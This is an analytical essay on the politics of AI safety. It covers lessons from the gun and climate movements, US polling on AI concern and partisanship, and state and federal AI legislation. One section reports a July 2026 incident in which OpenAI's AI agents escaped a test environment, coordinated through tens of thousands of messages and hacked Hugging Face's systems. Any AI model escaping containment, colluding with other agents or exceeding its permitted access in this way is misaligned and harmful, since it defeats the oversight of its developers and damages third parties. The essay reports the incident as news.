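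In *Firepower* (2021), the political scientist Matthew Lacombe traces the association's strength to before this revolt. He studied decades of editorials in its magazine and concluded that the association had long encouraged gun owners to see themselves as a distinct group of responsible citizens whose way of life was under threat. Its new leaders could then bring the Republican Party a constituency that already existed. Gun control advocates had no similar constituency. In *Disarmed* (2006), Kristin Goss argues that they relied too much on experts and ambitious national laws and never built a mass movement through smaller, local victories.

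Goss's account supports Trevor Levin's preference for small wins. It also supports advocates of AI safety who want to organise the public, since the insiders in this case had majority opinion on their side and lost to people who cared more. It gives little support to the idea that a visible disaster would settle the argument. School shootings are highly visible, but after each one many Americans blame the weapon and many others blame the killer or the lack of an armed guard. An AI disaster might likewise lead some people to demand a pause and others to demand that the United States build better defensive AI, and faster.

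In 2000 the gunmaker Smith & Wesson compromised much as DuPont had, agreeing with the Clinton administration to fit safety locks and change how it sold guns. Gun owners boycotted the company and nearly ruined it. DuPont's customers never punished it for compromising, because using CFCs was not part of their identity. AI has no equivalent of the NRA at present, and most chatbot users would not notice a safety test. That could change if a law took away something people felt was theirs, such as a model they ran on their own computer or an AI companion they talked to every night.

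### Climate as a model for AI

Social Change Lab has also asked whether AI safety could become a movement like the climate movement. In *AI is on the march*, Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025) describe a movement that is small, concentrated in richer countries and split between those who campaign on present harm and those who campaign on extinction. They estimate that civic safety initiatives receive less than 0.1% of global AI funding. Rogers told Transformer that one of the main lessons from climate campaigning is to use diverse tactics, with some groups trying to change how the public thinks and others pressing for particular changes.

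In Waging Nonviolence (2025), Social Change Lab argues that protests about AI stay local because nobody has connected them, whereas the climate movement turned scattered complaints into a worldwide demand. One of its examples is Robert Williams, a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after facial recognition software misidentified him. The article credits activists who rallied around his case with forcing cities like San Francisco to ban the technology. But San Francisco passed its ban in May 2019, before police arrested Williams in January 2020, so his case can't have started the wave of bans. It did make the harm easier to picture and may have helped campaigners elsewhere.

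The report's description of AI campaigning is more convincing than its predictions about what would make that campaigning succeed. The climate movement has mobilised people successfully, but climate is also one of the most partisan issues in the United States, so an AI movement that copied it might attract crowds and also divide opinion along party lines. Social Change Lab also has some interest in the answer, because the funders it listed in its Manifund application include the Climate Emergency Fund, which pays for disruptive climate protest. The lab did preregister its Just Stop Oil analysis and publish the data, which makes that study easier to trust than its general advice.

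Some connections between AI safety campaigners and other movements have begun to form. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes a 2026 protest in London supported by Global Action Plan, an environmental group that coordinated demonstrations against data centres the same weekend. The protesters whom the reporter asked hadn't been following that week's biggest AI story, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which suggests that the organisers had reached people well outside the usual circle. A crowd like that is harder to dismiss as a handful of specialists, but it is also harder for a passer-by to tell who wants cleaner electricity, who wants a testing law and who wants to stop superintelligence altogether.

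## What opinion surveys show about attention and the party gap

American opinion on climate change took about a decade to split along party lines. Most Americans have been hearing about advanced AI for less than four years, and surveys can help show whether opinion on AI is going the same way. They need to measure both how many people treat AI as a priority and how far Republicans and Democrats differ about it.

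Pollsters can measure a change in public attention or the party gap only by repeating the same question in the same words, because new wording can shift the answers as much as a year of news. In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked whether AI was advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace, and 63% of adults said too quickly (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). The Associated Press and NORC asked a similar question from 24 to 28 September, after a summer of alarming incidents, and 64% said "too fast" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

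The two polls aren't good evidence of whether opinion changed over the summer. In Pew's poll, 16% of respondents chose "not sure", while almost everybody in the later poll said too fast, too slow or about right. The share who think AI is moving too fast looks unchanged if we count the undecided, but it fell from 75% to 65% if we leave them out.

### Urgent, but twenty-ninth

Voters readily call AI regulation urgent when a pollster asks about AI alone. In a Fox News poll from May, 40% of registered voters said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% said it was very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

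AI does much worse when surveys compare it with other issues. Blue Rose Research (2026), a polling firm that works for Democrats, ranked it 29th of 39 issues in January. In Pew's survey about the midterm elections, it came 11th of 16. These ranks don't show that AI rose from 29th to 11th, because the longer list includes many issues that the shorter one leaves out.

Blue Rose also found that AI had gained more importance over the previous year than any other issue. This is the best available evidence that attention is growing, though an issue that starts near the bottom has more room to rise. In Navigator Research's *2025 Wrapped*, 44% of Americans counted jobs and the economy among their priorities at the end of 2025, while immigration had dropped out of the top five, at 27%. AI could go from very few mentions to being a priority for a fifth of the public and still rank below immigration.

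Rankings may also understate how much AI matters in elections. In GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* (2026), Noah Daponte-Smith, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, said he expected AI to be "background music", making people more anxious about the economy without dominating the campaign. A voter angry about her electricity bill may blame a data centre, yet tell a pollster that her main issue is the cost of living. Her anger would help a candidate who promises cheaper electricity but do little for one who promises safety tests.

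### The same question since 2021

The longest survey series measures worry about AI, which is easier to track than the priority people give it. Pew has asked Americans six times whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the results by age, and *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) compares the parties up to 2025. The table shows the share of respondents who were more concerned than excited.

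| Survey | All adults | Aged 18–29 | Aged 50–64 | More worried party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 31% | 41% | Republicans, by about 15 points |
| December 2022 | 38% | 29% | 43% | Republicans |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 42% | 59% | Republicans, by 13 |
| August 2024 | 51% | 39% | 56% | Republicans |
| June 2025 | 50% | 47% | 52% | Democrats, by 1 |
| June 2026 | 52% | 55% | 47% | – |

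Pew Research Center worded the 2021 question slightly differently, according to its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), so strictly comparable figures begin in December 2022. Nearly all of the rise came in the following eight months. Since then the total has stayed between 50% and 52%, and differences that small could be due to chance.

Overall concern about AI stayed flat because changes within groups largely cancelled out. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. Between 2023 and 2025, it fell by nine points among Republicans, to 50%, and rose by five among Democrats, to 51%, so it was no longer more common among Republicans.

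In a May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, reported in HotHardware's *Most Americans Fear AI Is A Threat To Humanity*, 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity. The figure was 70% among people who had voted for Donald Trump in 2020 and 60% among Joe Biden voters. HotHardware noted that the poll didn't establish which risks people had in mind, and some may have been thinking of lost jobs.

On two other repeated survey questions, worry about AI fell between 2023 and 2025, then rose in 2026. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. When Quinnipiac University (2026) asked employed adults about the threat to their own jobs, 24% were very or somewhat concerned in May 2023, 21% in April 2025 and 30% in March 2026. Responses to Pew's question show no such dip, perhaps because people can become more hopeful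 about AI's effects and still feel uneasy about encountering it everywhere.

Pew's question also doesn't measure how strongly people feel. Someone who was mildly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is furious now would give the same answer both times. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who say they are angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. This matters to campaigners because angry people are probably more likely than uneasy ones to phone a senator.

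### A gap of one point, and a gap of twenty-two

*Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC in which 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, a party gap of 22 points. Fifteen months earlier, Pew had found a gap of one point on concern about AI in daily life. The two polls asked different questions, so the difference between these gaps doesn't show that the parties moved 21 points apart.

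The two questions measure different things. A Republican may dislike having chatbots in her children's school and still think the country can't risk slowing down while China is developing AI too. In Pew's survey she would say she was more concerned than excited, and in the later poll she would say that the pace was about right. Pew also offered "equally concerned and excited", which 38% of adults chose, so people with mixed feelings didn't have to pick a side. By September, speed was also in political dispute. Trump had publicly opposed slowing down, so the question about pace was partly about whether respondents agreed with him.

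Similar questions can also produce very different party gaps. In a poll that YouGov (2026) ran from 29 May to 1 June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of only five points. Some of the difference from September may reflect a real change in opinion, because a lot happened over the summer. But YouGov counted independents separately, whereas many pollsters count independents who lean towards a party as supporters of that party. The two organisations also recruit respondents differently. We can't tell from these two polls how much each of these factors mattered.

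Questions repeated over time are better evidence of whether the parties are moving apart. The confidence figures in the table below come from Gottfried and colleagues, except those on AI acting in the public interest, which come from Rutgers University. The figures on regulation and data centres come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which compares two surveys taken a few months apart.

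| Share who agree | First survey | Latest survey |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI | 2024: Democrats 54%, Republicans 70% | February 2026: Democrats 74%, Republicans 61% |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to use AI responsibly | 2024: Democrats 59%, Republicans 60% | February 2026: Democrats 65%, Republicans 53% |
| Confident that AI will act in the public interest | Late 2024: Democrats 56%, Republicans 45% | August 2026: Democrats 44%, Republicans 56% |
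| Government has done too little to regulate AI | February–March 2026: Democrats 77%, Republicans 53% | June–July 2026: Democrats 80%, Republicans 58% |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | February–March 2026: Democrats 57%, Republicans 39% | June–July 2026: Democrats 69%, Republicans 54% |

In 2024 Republicans were more distrustful of government regulation than Democrats by 16 points, but by 2026 Democrats were more distrustful by 13 points. The obvious reason is that Trump replaced Biden, since people tend to trust the government more when their own party runs it. Anderson and Bishop found in March 2025 that Democrats trusted the European Union more than the United States to regulate AI effectively, by 54% to 36%, while Republicans trusted the United States more.

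Democrats and Republicans were equally doubtful about AI companies in 2024, but by 2026 they were 12 points apart. A change of president can't explain this gap as easily, because the same firms were building AI under both presidents. The Rutgers result is more striking, since the parties swapped positions while overall confidence in AI barely moved. John Zaller's theory of elite cues would predict something like this. Trump has made AI development part of his economic programme, so people who follow politics closely now hear the technology praised by leaders whom Republicans tend to trust and Democrats tend to distrust.

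The gap didn't keep growing through 2026, however. On whether the government has done too little, it was 24 points in the spring and 22 in early summer, a difference well within sampling error. Both parties moved slightly towards wanting more regulation. The gap on that question therefore already exceeded 20 points before the summer's incidents, which is another reason to doubt that events between June and September created the 22-point gap on speed, though they may have widened a smaller one.

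AI is still much less partisan than climate change in that most Democrats and most Republicans hold the more cautious view on speed and regulation. The parties differ mainly in the size of those majorities. In the Associated Press poll, most people in both parties also wanted the government to keep AI under human control and to protect workers. When asked about competing goals, Republicans gave more weight to economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats to minimising environmental harm.

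### Neither party owns the issue

Voters who think AI is moving too fast haven't decided which party would slow it down. In the Associated Press poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Although 67% disapproved of how Trump handles the issue, the Democrats haven't gained much from that.

A poll can make the public look more partisan about AI by leaving out the option of choosing neither party. When Fox News (2026) asked voters in April which party would handle AI better, 51% said the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, so almost everyone took a side. In an NBC News poll a few weeks earlier that offered other options, 33% said both parties were bad at dealing with AI and another 24% saw little difference between them (The Washington Times, 2026). Both polls show a near tie between the parties, but someone who saw only the Fox result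 might think Americans had already divided into two camps.

The political scientist Matt Levendusky said that shared concern about AI offers "real potential rewards to either party" if it can persuade the public that its approach is right (Miami Herald, 2026). This is encouraging for anyone who wants politicians to compete over safety. But those rewards could also make the issue partisan, because a party that wins a reputation for handling AI well gives its opponents a reason to attack its policy.

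### When nearly everyone agrees

Democrats and Republicans agree most in surveys about specific remedies. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 2,509 adults nationally in February 2026, then 19,564 adults in competitive states and congressional districts in May and June. Its *Common Ground 2026* (2026) reports that in the national survey, 85% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans favoured a new federal agency to monitor and regulate AI. An international treaty to regulate large-scale AI had the support of 82% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans. In the competitive states and districts, Republican support for the agency ranged from 66% to 85%.

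These party gaps of four and six points are much smaller than Annenberg's 22-point gap on whether the government has done too little. One reason is that the programme was looking for common ground, so it asked about policies on which earlier polls had consistently found majorities in both parties. Its survey can confirm that this agreement exists in a particular state, but it can't show how much the parties agree about AI policy in general. The respondents also came from online panels that people choose to join.

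The description of the agency also matters. Respondents read that it would try to anticipate problems, define best practices, make recommendations and enforce regulation. These all sound sensible, and the description quoted in the results doesn't mention a budget, a delay to new products or a company that might move abroad. Opponents would raise such drawbacks in a real campaign. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* noted that some in the industry were already warning that such rules could slow development and help China.

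The programme's usual method partly addresses this problem. In the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, respondents received a briefing and arguments for and against each proposal before they answered. The Program's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) documents an earlier survey of 1,202 adults, conducted in July and August 2025. The Program found that people were receptive to the argument that regulation could harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured all five domestic proposals, which is stronger evidence of support than answers from people who have never heard an objection.

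But supplying arguments can itself raise agreement. Someone who has never thought about licensing AI models might otherwise say she doesn't know. After a briefing that explains a problem and then offers a remedy, she has a reason to say yes. The survey also presents both sides' arguments at similar length and in the same calm tone, without attaching a politician's name to them. Outside the survey, a Republican would probably first hear about the agency from a Republican leader who was for or against it. In the experiments on climate messages, a message of denial reduced belief even when people also read a good argument for action. The Maryland results show what people might think after hearing both sides presented fairly, which happens with few issues.

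Support for regulation is usually lower when a survey makes people choose between two goals. When Rutgers asked whether AI should face strict regulation because of its risks or minimal regulation to promote innovation, 59% chose strict regulation and 25% chose minimal. That is still a large lead, and a senator who expects opposition would learn more from it than from an 80% majority for an agency in a question that mentions no drawbacks.

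The China argument has been less damaging than one might expect. In September 2023 the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, had YouGov put five versions of it to 1,118 Americans, and a majority rejected each one, according to Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*. In the same poll, 63% of voters said regulation should actively aim to prevent superintelligence. Because the think tank commissioned the questions, an opponent of regulation might have worded the argument more persuasively. The poll also predates Trump's use of the argument as president, which gave his loyal supporters a new reason to accept it.

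### What happened in the first half of 2023

The largest change in any of these series is the 14-point rise in concern between Pew's surveys of December 2022 and the summer of 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, about two weeks before the earlier survey began, so most Americans hadn't yet tried it. Over the following months ChatGPT became widely used, Microsoft and Google released their own chatbots, and OpenAI released GPT-4. The same period included the pause letter, Yudkowsky's article in TIME, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and the one-sentence statement on extinction.

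There is only one survey reading from before these events and one from after, so the data can't show how much of the rise each event caused. The events also influenced one another. The letter named GPT-4 because GPT-4 had just been released, and newspapers gave the letter so much space partly because their readers had begun to use ChatGPT. If the warnings frightened people only because ChatGPT had made them believable, there may be no correct way to divide the 14-point rise between the two.

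Gottfried and colleagues report that the share of adults who use ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 44% in 2026, though Pew changed the question slightly for the last survey. Concern stayed level over that period, so people's experience of the products doesn't explain the later trend in any simple way. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. This may be because using AI reassures people, or because people who dislike it avoid it.

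Fear of job losses fits the recent figures better. Pew found that the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Among adults under 30 it rose from 61% to 73%, and this group accounts for most of the recent growth in general concern about AI. GZERO Media describes young graduates entering a poor job market in which companies blame AI for hiring fewer beginners. Fear of job losses is a plausible cause of the growing concern, but people who already dislike AI may also be more likely to believe that it will destroy jobs. YouGov (2026) found that opinion on AI's overall economic effect hadn't changed significantly between September 2025 and February 2026, so the worry may be more about particular careers than the economy as a whole.

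### Data centres and everything else

Annenberg's surveys come closest to separating one cause from the others, because the same 1,241 people answered both times. Opposition to new data centres in respondents' areas rose from 49% to 61% in about four months. Comparing each person's two answers gives a rise of 12.5 points, far too large to be due to chance. Opposition rose in both parties, slightly more among Republicans.

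People turned against data centres that spring, but their opinions about AI itself hardly changed. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65% to 68%, and the share who expected AI to harm the country fell from 42% to 40%. Both changes could be due to chance.

Electricity prices are a likely cause of the opposition to data centres. According to GZERO Media, prices rose by 6.9% in 2025, and data centres accounted for roughly 40% of the growth in demand. Abigail Spanberger was elected governor of Virginia that year after promising to make data centres pay their fair share. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) found that the most appealing approach to building more data centres was one that protected consumers from high costs and environmental damage. Many opponents might therefore accept a data centre that paid its fair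 share and used clean power, and campaigners would probably be wrong to count them as supporters of a pause on advanced AI.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models. An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions with little supervision, and OpenAI had been testing how well these agents could hack. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI established four days later that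 its own agents were probably responsible.

AI safety advocates had warned for years that a capable system might escape its developers' control, and the July attack was a public example. The surveys can't show whether it changed public opinion. Pew finished its last survey on 28 June, two weeks before the attack. Annenberg's ended on 19 July, the day before OpenAI worked out whose agents were involved. The Rutgers survey took place afterwards, in August, but the previous reading was from late 2024, so the rise in anger could also reflect 20 months of other news. The Associated Press poll in September used a question with no matching reading from June.

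If Pew had repeated its question in September, the result would still have been hard to interpret. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, on 3 September. Dario Amodei called for slower development on 12 September, and Trump rejected guardrails within two days. While the Associated Press poll was under way, the press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after another incident. A respondent who said "too fast" might have been reacting to any of these events or to none. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times, said his main worry was self-driving trucks taking his job, then brought up *The Terminator*. A survey would record him as one person who thinks AI is developing too fast, and a campaigner couldn't learn from that which fear to address.

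### What the campaigns might have added

The campaigns since 2023 have had no visible effect on Pew's series. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and the statement calling for a ban on superintelligence both appeared between the surveys of June 2025 and June 2026, when concern went from 50% to 52%. This rules out a very large effect, unless something else was reducing concern at the same time, but a smaller effect could still be useful. A campaign could persuade a million people, less than half of one per cent of American adults, without any survey of this size detecting it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was also meant to reach politicians, who don't appear in such surveys as a group.

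Comparison with Britain could help separate the effect of American politics from the other causes. People in Britain got the same chatbots and read about the same open letters, but their own government raised no equivalent of Trump's objections, and Labour kept the safety institute that the Conservatives had set up. If British opinion stayed united while American opinion divided, that would point to party leaders as the cause. The British polls that campaigners usually cite, such as one in which 89% wanted an independent regulator, can't show whether this happened because each measures opinion at a single moment. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries where Pew has asked about it. Since chatbots and warnings of extinction both cross borders easily, something in each country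 must also affect how worried people are. But the comparison can't separate the effect of the chatbots from that of the warnings, because they reached other countries together.

Comparisons within a country are more promising. Researchers could survey the same people before and after a company announces a data centre in their county, and compare them with people in similar counties without such an announcement. For a sudden event such as the Hugging Face break-in, they could use a poll already under way and compare people who answered just before the news with people who answered just after. A campaign group could get even stronger evidence by choosing at random which towns receive its advertisements or meetings, then asking residents of all the towns the same questions. Until someone runs such studies, the national series can show when opinion changed and in which party, but the reasons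 remain mostly a matter of judgement.

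## How legislators and presidents have divided over AI safety

Unlike voters, who can want AI regulated without saying how, legislators have to vote for or against particular bills. Jacobson and colleagues have made the closest study of what makes such votes partisan. They surveyed American state legislators and traced how five AI bills became law in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado. None of these bills dealt with catastrophic risk. Since then, California, New York, Congress and the White House have all fought over regulating the most advanced AI, which provides a partial test of the study's conclusions.

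### What splits a state legislature

In December 2021 the researchers emailed 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states answered. Asked to choose between two statements, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans said AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, rather than something that would be easy to address. Almost two-thirds of all respondents wanted to start regulating at once, but the parties disagreed about how. Among Democrats, 67% favoured formal government regulation, compared with only 38% of Republicans. Another 53% of Republicans preferred looser oversight, and 8% preferred to let the industry regulate itself.

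The sample included only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so the 29-point gap on formal regulation could plausibly be anything from about 12 to 46 points. The six-point gap on risk could easily be due to chance.

The bills illustrate the four sources of partisanship that Jacobson and colleagues list: problem definition, remedy, messenger and existing policy area. In Idaho in 2019, the definition mattered most. A Republican sponsor wanted to regulate software that helps courts decide whether to release defendants before trial. His side first argued that the software might be racially biased, and opponents denied it. The sponsor then dropped the requirement to prove the software free of bias and asked only for openness, arguing that nobody could see how it weighed each fact about a defendant. The Republican-dominated legislature passed the bill unanimously. The sponsor also had an ally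 in the bail insurance industry, which stood to lose business to the software. Its trade association helped draft the bill.

In 2019 Illinois legislators from both parties agreed to require employers to tell job applicants when AI analyses their video interviews, and to get their consent. Two years later an amendment required employers who relied only on AI to choose whom to interview in person to report applicants' race. Although the amendment carried no penalties, a small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against it.

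Colorado passed two AI laws in consecutive years, and only one of them split the parties completely.

| | Insurance pricing (2021) | Facial recognition (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it regulated | Private insurers | Police and public schools |
| Main complaint | Discrimination against protected groups | Several, including bias and poor accuracy |
| Supporters who testified | Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups | Six academics, among others |
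| Opponents who testified | Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce, two insurance agents | A security industry association and the software company Clearview AI |
| Academic witnesses | None | Six, all in favour |
| Vote | Party line | Some Republicans in favour |

Academics may well have reassured some Republicans, since both parties in the survey ranked them second among the people to consult about AI's ethical and social effects. But the two bills differed in almost every other way too, and comparing only two bills can't show which differences mattered. The insurance bill put a burden on private companies with experienced lobbyists, whereas the facial recognition bill restricted public agencies, and only two witnesses opposed it. Its sponsors had also combined policing with education, where the parties had less history of conflict over the subject.

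The study has other limits. Only about 2% of the legislators who received the survey answered it, and none of those who answered came from California or Texas. The case studies cover bills enacted between 2019 and 2022, so they leave out any that failed because the parties disagreed. Jacobson and colleagues also suspect that some of the agreement they found was a "pseudo-consensus". A Democrat might accept a weak notification rule as a first step, while a Republican might accept it to prevent a stronger one, and they would disagree as soon as somebody proposed the stronger rule.

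### SB 1047 and the laws that followed

California's SB 1047 was a much more demanding bill, and it divided Democrats. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10^26 calculations. Their developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

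The state Senate first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1, and that August both chambers approved the final version by about three to one. By then Nancy Pelosi and eight other California Democrats in Congress had come out against it. The eight argued in a joint letter that the bill focused on extreme scenarios and would discourage developers from sharing their models. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September. He argued that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger, since a small model used for a sensitive purpose may do more harm than a large one, and that the law might give the public a false sense of security.

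Newsom then asked a group led by academics for advice. It recommended more openness from developers, and in September 2025 he signed Wiener's follow-up bill, SB 53. The law makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Wiener had dropped the earlier bill's compulsory audits, shutdown requirement and special liability for catastrophes.

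The sequence fits the findings from the earlier state bills, since a softer remedy with academic backing succeeded where a harder one had failed. It also bears on the disagreement between Nate Soares and the drafter of SB 1047, who thought a weaker bill might have survived. SB 53 was weaker and did survive, which supports the drafter's view. Soares could answer that the fight over SB 1047 made SB 53 possible by showing Newsom that the demand for regulation would not go away. Both may be right, and the considerable improvement in AI during the intervening year may also have helped SB 53 pass.

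New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. All 21 Republicans who voted in the state Senate supported it, and a Democrat cast the only vote against it. In the Assembly, no Democrat opposed it and Republicans split almost evenly. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. A state legislature can therefore pass a law on catastrophic risk without a party-line vote, at least when the law mainly requires plans and reports.

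### Ninety-nine to one

Congress had meanwhile come close to stopping states from enforcing such laws. In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to President Trump's tax and spending bill. The bill passed the House by one vote, with no Democratic support. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for it, later said she hadn't known it contained the moratorium and would have voted no if she had.

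In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, objected that it would endanger laws like her state's, which protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for such laws and for children's safety. Steve Bannon and his ally Mike Davis had been attacking the moratorium on Bannon's programme, *War Room*, and urging listeners to phone their senators. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day, saying it would still let technology companies exploit children, artists and conservatives.

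Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Republicans voted 52 to 1 for removal, and Democrats and the independents who sit with them voted 47 to 0. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep the moratorium.

That margin exaggerates the opposition. Cruz wanted a moratorium but voted to remove this one, because by then it was going to lose and there was little to gain from defending it on the record. If every Democrat was opposed, the moratorium's opponents needed only four Republicans, because the bill required a simple majority, Republicans held 53 seats, and the vice president could break a tie.

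It is hard to say how much Bannon contributed. Blackburn changed her mind within about a day, while he and Davis were campaigning, and a Republican senator has reason to fear Bannon's audience. But she had objected before the deal, and she was also hearing from musicians and children's safety groups. Seventeen Republican governors had written to Congress to defend their states' right to make laws. The reasons she gave were about children, artists and conservatives, not about losing control of advanced AI. States kept the power to regulate AI, which safety advocates needed, largely because of people with other concerns.

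### The White House against a Utah Republican

By November 2025 Republicans in Congress were again looking for a way to block states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They considered attaching a ban on such enforcement to the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out.

Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on 11 December that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the White House also asked Congress in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. The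 privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no such power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

Pressure can change a law without a court ruling. In 2024 Colorado passed a broad AI law, mainly about discrimination in decisions such as hiring. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both challenged it in court. Before any judge ruled, the legislature passed a replacement that relies on notices, which the Democratic governor, Jared Polis, signed in May 2026. EPIC said the new law removed many of the safety and testing requirements.

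The White House put pressure on its own party in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work at Google, proposed a bill much like California's law, which would have required developers of the largest models to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The bill passed a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The bill did not advance after that.

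Defying the White House on AI does not seem to have hurt Fiefia politically. In June he beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, though a local primary depends on many things besides AI, so this doesn't prove that Republican voters wanted his bill. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia withdrew the bill himself and plans to bring it back.

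At the same discussion, Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA made the industry's case for overriding state laws, which is that a company operating in 50 states may face 50 sets of rules, some of them conflicting. He gave the example of states that require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal information needed to do so. A small company might leave a state where compliance is too hard. Fiefia answered that states can try different approaches and that "three years is a lifetime in AI", so a freeze on state laws would prevent states from responding to new risks. But he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. This is a significant concession, because safety advocates care most about those risks and Congress has not yet passed a law on them.

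### Who sponsors what in Congress

On 4 June 2026 two House members, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, tried to settle both questions together in a draft bill, the Great American AI Act. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and in return required outside audits of the leading companies. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against the freeze.

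On 23 July, the two introduced the part about frontier developers, the companies building the most advanced models, as a separate bill called the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It was one of several bills with sponsors from both parties. The table draws on Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) and Giella's *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (2026).

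| Bill | Main sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | Require audits, safety assessments and incident reports; let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Nathaniel Moran (Republican), Ted Lieu (Democrat) | Require the most powerful systems to have a means of shutdown; let federal officials order its use |
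| Stop Rogue AI Act | Mike Lawler (Republican), Josh Gottheimer (Democrat) | Write national standards for identifying and monitoring AI agents |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Josh Hawley (Republican), Chris Murphy (Democrat) | Let people sue over hacking by AI agents |
| AI Emergency Button Act | John Kennedy (Republican) | Require developers to be able to shut down an advanced model |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (Democrat) | Ban the release of superintelligence; pause advanced development until a new agency exists |

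The ban is the only bill here whose named sponsors all come from the left. That broadly matches the survey of state legislators, in which the parties agreed about the risks but disagreed about how strictly to regulate. The match is imperfect, though, because Republicans have sponsored two bills that include a strong remedy, a federal power to switch off a company's product. They may find an emergency power easier to accept than a permanent regulator because it places no burden on a company until something goes badly wrong.

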